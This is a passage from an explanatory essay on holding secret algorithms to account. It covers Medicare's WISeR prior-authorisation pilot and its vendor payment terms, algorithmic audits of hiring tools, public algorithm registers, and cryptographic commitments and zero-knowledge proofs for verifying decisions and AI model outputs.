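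Curry needed approval because of WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), a pilot in Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, started the pilot in six states on 1 January 2026 and plans to continue it until the end of 2031. Doctors treating patients in the government-run part of Medicare have rarely had to ask permission in advance. For WISeR, CMS chose more than a dozen kinds of treatment that it considers prone to waste or fraud, including spinal injections, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. It assigned six technology companies, one in each state, to check requests and encouraged them to use AI.

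CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* and CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Provider Factsheet* set out the steps:

1. The doctor and patient decide on a treatment. The doctor sends a request with medical records to the vendor, or to the regional contractor that handles Medicare claims, which passes it on.
2. The vendor checks the request against Medicare's existing coverage rules. It should normally answer within three days, or two if delay could endanger the patient's life or health.
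3. If the request meets the rules, the vendor approves it, and Medicare will generally pay.
4. Before the vendor can refuse a request, a licensed clinician must review it. The vendor then sends the doctor its detailed reasons.
5. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with another clinician.
6. She can also treat the patient anyway, after giving notice that Medicare may not pay. The regional contractor then denies the claim, and the doctor or patient can appeal.

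A doctor may skip the request altogether and treat the patient first. In that case the vendor reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

Several organisations are therefore involved in each refusal. The vendor's software and clinician assess the request, the regional contractor formally denies the claim, and CMS wrote the programme's rules. A patient who wants someone to answer for a mistake has to work out which organisation made it.

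### What the vendors earn

CMS pays the vendors a share of the money that Medicare saves when it does not pay for a treatment. They earn nothing for an approval. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes the calculation for a refused request, which amounts to:

payment = average cost × (1 − discount) × payment rate × quality multiplier

- The *average cost* is what Medicare typically spends on that treatment in the region.
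- The *discount* allows for claims that Medicare would have refused without WISeR. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) gives 3% as an example.
- The *payment rate* is the vendor's share of the savings. It can be as much as 20%, according to EFF's account in Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*.
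- The *quality multiplier* lowers the payment if the vendor is slow or inaccurate. A CMS guide that EFF obtained puts the reduction for low scores at only 5–10%.

If a treatment costs $10,000 on average, with a discount of 3% and a payment rate of 20%, a vendor with a good quality score earns $1,940 for refusing it. With the largest payment reduction, the vendor earns $1,746.

Anyone with these terms can test how well the penalty works. Suppose a vendor correctly refuses 1,000 such requests. If it also wrongly refuses 200 and its quality score drops to the lowest level, it receives 90% of the payment for 1,200 refusals, which is worth as much as full payment for 1,080. It has gained from its mistakes. It would lose money only if doctors and patients got at least 89 of the 200 wrong refusals reversed, since CMS does not pay for those. (This leaves out the vendor's costs, and the possibility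 that CMS withholds its payments or removes it from the programme.)

So the safeguard depends heavily on how many people challenge a refusal. The lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that the insurer's patients rarely appealed, and if that is true, few people may challenge refusals under WISeR either. Resubmitting a WISeR request is easier than appealing, and CMS does not pay the vendor for a refusal reversed on resubmission. But an appeal is possible only after the doctor has treated the patient and Medicare has denied the claim. If the patient gives up and goes without the treatment, there is no claim to appeal, and the vendor can keep its payment.

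### What CMS withheld and what a lawsuit released

CMS had announced before the launch that it would pay vendors a share of savings. Outsiders knew much less about the vendors' software and how CMS supervised it. On 29 January 2026, EFF filed a Freedom of Information Act request for contracts, audits and any tests of the vendors' technology for "accuracy, bias, explainability, and hallucinations" (EFF 2026). Hallucinations are false statements that an AI system presents as fact. CMS acknowledged the request in February but had released nothing when EFF sued in March, according to Healthcare Dive.

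EFF published about 1,000 pages from the lawsuit in September. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*, announced more than 800 further pages in October. On its page about the case, EFF lists what it has received so far, including:

- the agreements between CMS and the six vendors, with payment terms and grounds for penalties
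- the guide to audits and quality scores
- an internal plan from June 2025
- estimates of the programme's likely impact by the Office of the Actuary, which makes financial forecasts for CMS
- status reports with the number of requests and the time vendors took to answer
- doctors' comments on the Ohio vendor
- letters in which CMS asked four vendors to explain or correct problems, and the replies
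- applications from 66 companies that wanted to take part.

The list does not mention any tests of the software for accuracy or bias. CMS is still producing records, so such tests may appear in later ones.

CMS sent the letters between January and March. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, a Newsweek article from November 2026, describes their contents:

| Vendor | State | What CMS complained about |
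|---|---|---|
| Cohere Health | Texas | No letter among those released |
| Genzeon | New Jersey | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some of them for 23 days |
| Humata Health | Oklahoma | No letter among those released |
| Innovaccer | Ohio | Its online portal was still not working after CMS had extended the deadline |
| Virtix Health | Washington | Decision letters were blank or incomplete, and there were "denial patterns that raise questions" |
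| Zyter | Arizona | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients |

Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had dealt with most of the causes. Zyter blamed a late start and technical faults, which it said had not affected its clinical reviews. The released records contain no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer.

In the other records, EFF found a request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. Two vendors together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer had warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. CMS had decided not to delay the launch, so Innovaccer said it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready.

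### What outsiders could judge without seeing a model

Outsiders could draw several conclusions about the people in charge from these records, although none of the records shows how any vendor's software reaches a recommendation. CMS had designed a payment scheme that rewards refusals and takes back little when quality is poor. It had gone ahead on schedule even though a vendor had told it the software was unfinished. Patients in some states were waiting far longer than CMS had promised. A patient's chances of approval could depend on which company covered her state, since Innovaccer planned to approve everything in Ohio while Virtix refused most of what it decided in Washington.

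CMS told the public that WISeR covers only treatments that patients can safely wait for. According to EFF, the internal plan also lists services that CMS might add in later years, including cancer treatment and air ambulances, for which decisions would be more urgent. People can object to such an expansion in advance if they know about it.

The records cannot show how many refusals were wrong. CMS picked these treatments because it thought doctors were overusing them, so a high refusal rate would be expected if CMS was right. Hanson points out that the letters do not establish that any patient lost medically necessary care. In comments to CMS, doctors described cancelled operations and patients in pain, but people with complaints are more likely to fill in a feedback form. A survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, which Hanson also cites, is somewhat stronger evidence of delay. It found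 that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for treatments that patients used to receive within about two weeks.

Other forums acted without technical details too. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined only the public notice that had launched the pilot. In May, it concluded in *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026) that the notice was a rule that the department should have sent to Congress before it took effect. GAO rejected the department's argument that the notice was only guidance, because the new procedure could change the outcome of claims and so affected the rights of doctors and patients.

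Senators who opposed WISeR then tried to repeal it, but in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering their proposal. A House committee had approved a ban on federal spending on the pilot, but that bill stalled. Congress instead passed a temporary funding law that expires on 11 December 2026, so opponents may soon have another chance. CMS has made at least one concession. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that in April CMS postponed applying the pilot to two treatments, deep brain stimulation and a form of spinal surgery, to allow more time to prepare.

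### The agency's case

CMS has given much of a system-level justification for WISeR. It cites an estimate that waste accounts for about a quarter of US health spending, and another that Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Needless procedures can also injure patients. Government-run Medicare pays doctors for each service, which gives them an incentive to provide too many, and criticism of the vendors' incentive to refuse needs to take that into account.

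The agency can also cite earlier programmes. After it began to require approval for certain outpatient procedures, such as eyelid surgery and vein treatments, half-yearly spending on them fell from $51 million in 2019 to $35 million in 2023. An evaluation of a similar scheme for routine ambulance trips found no harmful effect on emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. These results support requiring approval in advance, but they are weaker evidence for WISeR's payment scheme. According to GAO, CMS normally pays its regional contractors for reviews based on what the work costs them, so those contractors do not have a similar financial reason to refuse requests.

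CMS lists several protections against wrongful refusals. Medicare's coverage rules stay the same, and CMS audits the vendors' decisions against them. A clinician must confirm each refusal, although a busy reviewer may just agree with the software. A vendor gets only one payment for a patient's treatment, however often it refuses the request, and must pay for every resubmission. If someone appeals successfully, CMS withholds the vendor's payment or takes it back. An inaccurate vendor may have to leave the programme.

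CMS could fairly cite the letters as proof of its supervision. It noticed the problems within weeks, set deadlines and threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments. But the public could not see this until EFF's lawsuit led to the letters' release in October, after the Senate had voted.

### Fewer treatments, for better or worse

Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University made an early estimate of WISeR's effect by comparing the six pilot states with the rest of the country, before the launch and in the first six months after it. If use of a treatment falls more in the pilot states than elsewhere, WISeR is a likely cause. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that spinal injections fell by 15.0% relative to the earlier level, and the other targeted treatments by 19.5%.

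TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that use of all the targeted treatments fell by about 20%. That looks too high, since injections were the larger group and fell by less. HealthDay's figures imply a combined fall of roughly 16%. TechTarget also reports that the researchers found no significant change in treatments that did not need approval, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the drop.

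Supporters of WISeR can read this as success, and opponents can read it as proof that patients are losing care. Neprash says the study cannot yet show whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary. Some patients may have avoided a useless operation, while others may have given up after weeks of waiting.

To build an error profile for each vendor, independent clinicians would have to review random samples of approved and refused requests and judge which decisions were right. They would also need to follow patients whose doctors never requested approval, or stopped requesting it. CMS is already well placed to produce part of this profile, because it audits vendors' decisions and requires vendors to report how often they reverse them. It could publish those figures for each company without revealing any code.

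### Public registers of government algorithms

EFF waited more than seven months for its first large release of records and had to sue to get it. A public register, which is a website where government bodies describe the algorithms they use, can make some of this information public from the start.

The UK has a common template for such entries, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. A public body uses it to record what a tool does, why the body uses it, who is responsible for it, who supplied it, what data it relies on, how it influences decisions, how staff oversee it and what risks the body has identified. The government made the standard compulsory for its central departments in 2024. In March 2025 the Public Accounts Committee of the House of Commons reported that public bodies had published only 33 records by January 2025.

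A count of entries is a poor measure of compliance, because thirty-three could be nearly all the tools that qualify or a small fraction of them. Telling which requires a separate list of the tools departments have bought or built. An auditor could make that list from contracts and budgets, then check whether each tool has an entry.

The content of the entries matters as much as their number. If WISeR had had a register entry with the headings of the British template, Bill Curry could have learned before his first wasted journey that a company called Humata Health now reviews requests in Oklahoma, and that a clinician must confirm each refusal. He might still not have learned that the company earns money when Medicare does not pay for his injection, or how often its refusals are wrong. A register would be more useful to people like him if each entry had to include the supplier's payment terms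 and, once the system had been running for a while, the system's error rates.

A register would not include every system. The British standard allows exemptions for reasons such as national security, and a government could use a similar exemption to keep a programme like "Catch and Revoke" off the register entirely. Somebody with access to the confidential details has to examine the exempt systems on the public's behalf.

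## Letting inspectors see what the public cannot

An inspector can examine a secret system on behalf of people who may not see it themselves. DRCF's *Algorithmic audit*, a paper by British regulators, describes how this examination, or *audit*, may involve checking paperwork, testing outputs or studying the system's inner workings. The inspector may work for a regulator, do independent research or be hired by the organisation she inspects.

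What an inspector can find out depends on her access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *black-box* access, where auditors can only send inputs to a system and observe its outputs, from *white-box* access to its internals. It also describes *outside-the-box* access to information about how people built and use the system. Some of that information is in documents and logs, but an inspector can get some of it only by talking to staff.

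Suppose an employer uses a secret tool to score job applications, and a regulator wants to know whether it treats equally qualified applicants alike.

### Queries only

The inspector writes 1,000 applications and submits each one twice, changing only the name from a man's to a woman's, so both copies are equally qualified. Suppose only the man's copy passes in 50 pairs and only the woman's in 10. If each disagreement were equally likely to favor the man or the woman, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a million tests.

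*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should always be able to at least query the system. Queries are easy to repeat, show how the actual system behaves and still work when developers change the model's architecture. Mathbabe's *black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by an auditor, goes further by arguing that auditors have to determine whether something is going wrong, and that whoever fixes the problem should find its cause.

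But the test covers only the differences the inspector thought of. If the tool marks down career breaks, which more women than men may have, both copies of an application with a break lose the same points and the test finds nothing. The inspector then has to decide whether someone with a break is "equally qualified", and she cannot settle that by running more queries. Her invented applicants may also be unrealistic. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) raises this problem with audits of social media, where auditors' scripted accounts do not behave like real users.

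Queries also cannot show what recruiters do with the scores. Queries need little confidentiality, although publishing enough of the answers could reveal the rule, as Lena's and Omar's letters did.

### Documents and logs

Logs record what happened to real applicants, including at stages where people made the decisions. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) analyses about 497,000 records, covering 2017 to 2022, from Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency. The agency's analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, and draw up shortlists for employers.

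Overall, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. For full-time jobs, however, 9.00% of women reached the shortlist, compared with 11.87% of men, so the women's rate was 76% of the men's. Under a rule of thumb called the *four-fifths rule*, American regulators treat anything below 80% as a sign of possible discrimination. Part-time jobs showed no such gap. The records also contained nobody aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Somebody may have removed their records when cleaning the data.

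These figures do not show whether equally qualified women did worse, because the records held no information on qualifications, skills or experience. Nobody had recorded the analysts' search terms or the candidates the platform left out. TalentClue's owner withheld its matching logic from both the agency and the auditors. So Galdón-Clavell could not tell how much the candidates, the platform and the analysts each contributed to the gaps.

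With better logs, an inspector could compare men and women who had the same diplomas and years of experience. She would also be handling personal data about thousands of applicants, so she would have to protect their privacy as well as the employer's secrets.

### Model internals

White-box access lets the inspector search for unequal treatment more systematically. She can use the model's *gradients*, which measure how much the score would change if each input changed slightly, to find the details that affect the score most. If a career break or a hobby that mostly women list seems to lower the score, she can check this with a few queries. Casper and colleagues argue that access to internals and development records allows much more scrutiny than queries alone.

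However, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that white-box access typically excludes the training data. The inspector might see that career breaks lower the score but not know whether the model learned this from past recruiters' choices.

Code can also differ from the system in use. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) examined code that the social network X had published. X had left out its ranking models and live settings, so the audit could not establish which parts of the code were active or how they affected users. An inspector with legal powers could demand the missing parts.

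Model internals need the strictest confidentiality because competitors and cheats would find them most useful. The employer could let the inspector examine them on the employer's computers but not take copies. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) suggests that auditors should hold credentials, which they could lose for selling information to competitors or ignoring security rules.

### Staff and internal records

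Interviews and internal records can show what the designers meant by "qualified", whether they knew about a disparity, and what managers told recruiters to do with low scores. They can also reveal practices that the logs don't record. Brännström and colleagues imagine a hiring manager who lets friends through a selection meeting. In the logs, these candidates would look like any others who passed.

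Staff can forget things or protect their employer, so the inspector has to compare their accounts with the logs. She may also need to keep their names from the employer, because staff who report a problem could lose their jobs. According to *Access Denied* (2025), outside auditors rarely get such broad access to an organisation.

### Transparency as answerability

An applicant, a recruiter and an inspector need to know different things about the same tool. Brännström and colleagues therefore call a system transparent to a *role*, such as applicant or recruiter, if people in that role can answer their legitimate questions from the information they can access. The role's rights and duties determine which questions are legitimate. For example, a human resources (HR) manager who must ensure equal treatment can legitimately ask whether the process provides it.

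In slightly simplified form, let *Q* be the role's legitimate questions. Let *K* be the set of all the ways the system might work, or might have worked in a particular case, that fit what the role can reach. Treat each answer *a* to a question as the set of ways in which that answer is true. Then:

the system is transparent to the role if, for every question in *Q*, there is exactly one answer *a* such that *K* ⊆ *a*

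The information available to someone in the role must rule out every answer but one. Suppose a recruiter knows that software scores most applicants and people score the rest, but cannot see which scored a particular applicant. *K* then includes both possibilities, so the recruiter cannot determine how that applicant was scored.

The definition does not require that the recruiter understand the answer. Somebody still has to decide which questions are legitimate, and an employer that drew up the list itself could leave out the awkward ones.

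### A municipality's recruitment tool

Brännström and colleagues applied this idea to an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. The tool interviews applicants by chat, scores their answers and ranks them. The researchers interviewed recruiters, hiring managers, technical staff and the vendor's representatives for more than ten hours, and studied documents from the municipality and the vendor.

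They found one problem at the vendor and another at the municipality. The vendor's software scored each answer separately, but the vendor sent a minority of applicants to outsourced human scorers, who let earlier answers influence how they judged later ones. Two people who gave the same answer could therefore get different scores. Neither applicants nor recruiters could tell who had done the scoring, and an inspector who tested only the software would have missed the problem. At the municipality, recruiters and hiring managers chose the shortlist in meetings that they recorded only in personal notes and rough scores.

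The researchers judged whether people in five roles could settle 24 questions. If the municipality used the tool only to collect applications and remove people who lacked a mandatory requirement, the answers were as available as before. Giving the tool more influence changed some of them:

| Role and question | Before the tool | Tool replaces the staff's first scoring | Tool alone decides who gets an interview |
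|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter: does this candidate meet the criteria? | Yes | Partly | Not for applicants the tool cuts; partly for the others |
| Recruiter: can I verify consistent treatment without discrimination? | Yes | Yes from the design, partly from what happened | Not for applicants the tool cuts; at best partly for the others |
| HR manager: does the design treat everyone the same way? | Yes | Partly | Partly |
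| HR manager: can I trace where personal data go? | Yes | No | No |
| Appeals assessor: did staff follow the procedure? | No | Partly | Partly |

("Yes", "partly" and "no" mean that the person can, can partly or cannot settle the question.)

Before the tool, recruiters could check whether candidates were treated equally because they had scored the applications themselves, but probably not very well, since nobody properly recorded why the meetings favoured one candidate over another. The tool would have helped the appeals assessor by leaving better records.

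Both organisations acted on the findings. The municipality began logging informal decisions, and the vendor had to disclose which candidates people had scored. But this is a single case with two cooperative organisations, and the ratings are the researchers' own judgements. Brännström also co-owns the auditing firm that was paid for the assessment, but not for the academic research.

### How often audits find faults

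New York City offers a larger sample. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them audited every year for bias by race and sex, and to publish a summary. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting the results, and by early November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports.

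In 53% of the audits, at least one group was selected or given high scores at less than 80% of the comparison group's rate. All of these gaps involved race, or race and sex together. An earlier study found that 96% of 386 such ratios were above 80%. Both figures can be right, because each audit reports many ratios and a single low ratio puts an audit among the 53%.

Missing data make the real figure uncertain, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. To see how much this matters, suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 40 of the 100 applicants known to be women. The women's rate is then exactly 80% of the men's. If another 30 applicants did not state their sex, and all of them were women, the women's selection rate would lie between these limits:

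40 ÷ 130 = 31% if the tool selected none of the 30, and 70 ÷ 130 = 54% if it selected all of them

The women's rate could therefore be anywhere from 62% to 108% of the men's. When Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits, they found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 80% in the worst case. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others.

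Some audits had little to do with the employer's own decisions. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Auditors may also use test data if there are too few real cases, and some generated applicants' scores at random.

Even a flawless audit under this law would not show whether equally qualified applicants are treated alike, because the required figures compare whole groups without considering qualifications. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) describes a similar problem with audits of software that analyses DNA evidence, which can comply with a standard without achieving its intended purpose.

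### Whether anything changes afterwards

The New York law sets no pass mark for audits, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by the city. An employer may not use a tool whose last audit is more than a year old, but the researchers found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools.

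Audits elsewhere have had clearer effects. Researchers showed in 2018 that commercial face recognition worked less well on darker-skinned women, which put pressure on companies to improve it, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025). Slides by Penn HCI summarise a follow-up study, in which the companies that the researchers had contacted improved their services and other companies did not. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the pressure worked. Auditors also exposed discrimination in an algorithm used by the Dutch student finance agency, and the people affected obtained redress.

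What an audit can achieve also depends on the auditor's role. *AI auditing* (2024) finds that academics rarely demand concrete change when they report their results. Regulators can impose penalties. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) gives the example of Britain's data protection regulator, which fined TikTok for misusing children's data.

These cases cannot show how often audits lead to change, because people write about the successes. Companies do most AI audits internally, so outsiders may never hear about the faults the companies fixed or ignored.

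### Experts nobody checks

Pamuk worries about unaccountable experts partly because of who they are. Officials often do not understand the systems they use, so they hire experts from AI companies, often the same companies that built the systems. These experts have interests of their own and can choose to tell the public only what suits them. They also make moral choices when they decide what counts as bias. The inspector in the hiring example makes such a choice if she decides that a career break makes someone less qualified.

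Pamuk is writing about disclosure, but her objection applies even more strongly to confidential inspection. When Allegheny County published its data, researchers could at least dispute each other's conclusions, but if only one inspector sees the evidence, nobody else can dispute what that inspector concludes. *Outsider Oversight* cites an analysis of the accounting firm PwC's audits, which found that other researchers and campaign groups could not verify them because they were confidential.

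Many proposed laws rely on audits that companies commission, pay for, carry out and control themselves. An outside auditor is more independent, but still has reason to please a client who may hire her again. In New York, almost all the employers with reports for both 2023 and 2024 used the same auditor in both years. One auditor declared whether each tool had "passed" various standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published case in which this auditor had failed one. This does not prove that the auditor was lenient, since the tools may have been good, or clients with bad results may have stopped using a tool before they had to publish anything.

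### Making inspectors answerable

Statutory powers deal with part of the problem. A regulator that can demand records does not depend on the company's goodwill, and its staff can inspect trade secrets under a duty of confidentiality. The EU's AI Act lets regulators demand the source code of a high-risk system if they need it and have found that tests and documents are not enough. But a regulator also needs staff who are able to use these powers, and if it has to borrow those staff from the industry, Pamuk's objection applies again.

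Independence rules can limit the influence of money. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. It forbids fees that depend on the result and bars platforms from using the same auditor for more than ten years in a row. But the platform still chooses its auditor and can choose a friendlier one next time. A regulator could prevent this by appointing the auditor and charging the platform for the work.

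Published findings let other people check the inspector. *Outsider Oversight* recommends publishing limited results and reporting them directly to regulators, so that a company cannot hide bad ones. Casper and colleagues add that auditors should disclose what access they had and which methods they used. A reader would then know whether "no bias found" came from testing a thousand paired applications or from reading the company's paperwork. For important systems, the regulator could also let a second team examine the same confidential evidence.

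Liability for false statements would give auditors and companies a reason to be careful. One vendor in New York claimed that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not report how many applicants were in each group. If rejected applicants could sue over such a claim, the vendor would probably make a narrower one. But the applicants would need evidence held by the company to prove the claim false, so liability would work only if auditors had to keep their evidence and a court could see it. Liability would also do nothing about statements that are true but misleading.

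None of these rules defines what the inspector should count as bias. Legislators or regulators can decide that in public, after hearing from the people affected, and leave her to check whether the employer meets the standard. She would still have to make some judgements, but would have to explain them to a forum that could reject them. Pamuk accepts that transparency can help people contest decisions if other mechanisms check the experts' power.

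Even an honest inspector with full access sees a system only as it is during her visit. X's chief executive said in 2023 that the company updated its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours. If an employer changed its hiring tool that often, the inspector could approve Monday's version without knowing which version rejected an applicant on Thursday.

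## Proving that a secret rule was followed

An applicant whom the tool rejected on Thursday would want to know whether the employer used the version the inspector approved on Monday. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes how an organisation could prove to her that it did, without revealing how the tool works.

They call their goal *procedural regularity*, which means that an organisation decides every case under an announced set of rules and applies them consistently. This requires that:

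- the same rule produces every decision
- the organisation fixes the rule before it knows whom it will decide about, so that it cannot design the rule to harm a particular person
- anyone who has the rule and a person's data can reproduce the decision
- nobody with an interest in the outcome controls any random numbers that the rule uses.

An organisation can meet these conditions without making the rule public. It has to announce that a rule exists and make sure it cannot change the rule unnoticed.

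A taxpayer could know exactly how the tax authority picks returns for inspection and still suspect that an official had picked hers out of spite. Procedural regularity removes the official's power to do that. In Pettit's terms, it reduces domination, which knowing the rule alone would not do.

### Why publishing the code is not enough

Suppose a lottery operator publishes its entire program, which gives each entrant a random number and picks the entrants with the lowest numbers as winners. Anyone who reads the code can see that it is fair. But the program produces different numbers each time it runs, so nobody can reproduce the official result. Because any list of winners is consistent with the code, nobody could tell from the code if the operator had run it a thousand times and announced the run in which his cousin won, or had made up the winners without running it at all.

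Kroll and colleagues mention an employee of the Multi-State Lottery Association in the United States who was convicted of installing software on the computer that controlled a draw and using what he learned from it to buy winning tickets. Reading the official program would not have exposed the software he had added.

Decisions made without randomness raise a similar doubt, because the published program may not be the one in use. Many American jurisdictions require voting software to be certified before polling places can use it, but in many cases officials have installed newer, uncertified versions to get extra features or fix bugs. With machine learning, the source code may show only how the system learns from data, not the rule it has learned.

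### Fixing a secret rule in advance

Kroll and colleagues propose that the agency make a *commitment*, which they compare to a document in a sealed envelope. The agency can make one with a *hash function*, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a common hash function, "hello" gives a string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can feasibly work out the file from the string, or find two files that give the same string.

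The agency writes its rule as a program, picks a long random value and publishes the commitment:

C = H(rule, random value)

Here H is the hash function. The agency keeps the rule and the random value to itself.

A commitment has to be *hiding*, meaning that C reveals nothing about the rule. This is why the agency needs the random value. Suppose everyone guesses that the tax authority inspects people who deduct more than some whole percentage of their income. Without the random value, a tax cheat could hash all hundred versions of that rule and see which one gives C. The random value prevents this because he would have to guess it too, and it has far too many possibilities to try.

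The commitment must also be *binding*, meaning that the agency cannot later pretend that C stood for another rule. To do so, it would have to find a different rule and random value that give the same C, which a good hash function makes infeasible.

To *open* the commitment, the agency hands over the rule and the random value, and anyone can then hash them and compare the result with C. The date of publication has to be reliable, so Kroll and colleagues suggest printing commitments in a newspaper or in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

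### Proving each decision

A commitment to the rule shows when the agency fixed it, but not that the agency used it. The full procedure for a benefits claim would go like this:

1. Before deciding any claims, the agency publishes C, its commitment to the rule.
2. For each claimant, it publishes D, a commitment to her data, and O, a commitment to the outcome. Each uses a new random value.
3. It publishes a *zero-knowledge proof* that running the rule in C on the data in D gives the outcome in O. The proof reveals nothing else about the rule, the data or the outcome.
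4. Anyone can run a checking program on C, D, O and the proof. The program accepts or rejects the proof.
5. If the claimant disputes the decision, a court can order the agency to open the commitments. The court can then read the rule and confirm that it is the one the agency fixed at the start.

The agency should also give the claimant the random values for D and O. She could then check that D contains the facts she submitted and that O matches the letter she received. If every claimant's proof refers to the same C, the claimants all know that the agency applied the same rule to them.

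A prover can show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the numbers in it. In an example from Kroll and colleagues, a sales contractor proves that she has paid enough tax without revealing her prices. In many modern systems, the prover's computer records every step of the calculation and encodes the record so that a single false step spoils much of it. The computer commits to the encoded record and then reveals a few randomly chosen positions. If a false step spoils at least half of the positions, the chance that 100 random checks all miss it is (1/2)¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 10³⁰. The prover mixes random numbers into the record beforehand, so the checker learns nothing about the data from the revealed positions.

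Without the proof, a dishonest agency could publish a meaningless string as C. A court that ordered the agency to open the commitment would discover the deception, and might assume the worst, but it would still not know what rule the agency had used. The proof prevents this because the agency cannot produce it without knowing a rule and random value that give C.

### Drawing 100 tax returns out of 10,000

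Kroll and colleagues recommend combining random values from several sources, so that no one person controls the result. Suppose a tax authority wants to inspect 100 of 10,000 returns and uses a simple version of their method:

1. On 1 March, when all the returns are in, the authority picks a long random number *s*, which it keeps secret. It publishes a commitment to *s* and a commitment to the list of 10,000 taxpayer numbers.
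2. On 8 March, at a ceremony it has already announced, people from outside the authority roll 50 dice in public. The results form the public value *p*.
3. The authority's computer gives each return a ticket, H(*s*, *p*, taxpayer number), and converts it to a number between 0 and 1.
4. The authority inspects the 100 returns with the lowest tickets. Since the tickets are spread evenly, the cut-off will be close to 0.01.

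The authority cannot rig the draw, because it fixed *s* a week before anyone knew *p*. The people rolling the dice cannot rig it either, even with loaded dice, because they don't know *s* and so cannot tell which value of *p* would put a particular taxpayer among the 100. The authority and the people rolling the dice could rig the draw only by working together.

Suppose an official wants to inspect a journalist who has criticised him. In an honest draw, her chance of selection is 100 in 10,000, or 1%. If the official could repeat the draw in private with new random numbers, he would need about 100 attempts on average to select her, or about a million hashes, which an ordinary laptop can calculate in seconds. Fixing *s* and *p* in this way limits him to one attempt.

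The authority could prove that the draw was honest by publishing *s* afterwards, but then anyone who knew a neighbour's taxpayer number could work out whether she was under inspection. The authority could instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it calculated every ticket correctly and chose the lowest 100, without revealing *s* or the list.

The authority can also keep part of its selection rule secret. For example, it might halve the ticket of any return with a suspicious combination of deductions, which would roughly double that return's chance of inspection. If it committed to this rule before the returns came in, the proof would show that it had treated all such returns the same way, without revealing to cheats which combination to avoid.

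If the authority disliked the result, it could still claim to have lost *s* and ask for a new draw. To prevent this, it should have to leave a sealed copy of *s* with a court before the dice are rolled.

Kroll and colleagues apply their method to the US diversity visa lottery, which awards 50,000 immigrant visas a year. Some applicants suspect the State Department of favouring certain people, and winners can face reprisals from people who see a win as evidence of secret work for the United States. The department also initially reported wrong results for the 2012 lottery because of programming errors and lax management. Publishing every entrant's name would let outsiders check the draw but invade applicants' privacy. With commitments, a proof and a public random value, a winner could show that she had won by luck without anyone seeing the other applications.

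### How far proofs for neural networks have come

An agency can in principle prove the result of any program in this way, but making the proof takes much more computing than running the program. The extra computing matters little for a points system with 12 criteria like SCHUFA's, which needs only a few additions, but it matters much more for a large neural network, which performs billions of multiplications for each word it produces.

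*ZKTorch* (2025) reports that a proof for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters (weights), took 599 seconds to produce. An earlier system took 3,601 seconds on the same hardware.

In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic and its collaborators released FlashProve, which can prove, without revealing a model's weights, that the model produced a particular reply. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve handled about 110 tokens a second on one H100, a powerful AI chip. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA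 escribió* (2026). That is more than 5,000 times as long per token, although the hardware may have differed.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes another system from the same month, which proves longer texts but does not keep the weights secret. The table compares both systems with zkLLM, a 2024 system that *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured as a baseline.

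| System | Model and number of parameters | Time to make a proof | Size of the proof | Time to check it | Keeps the weights secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
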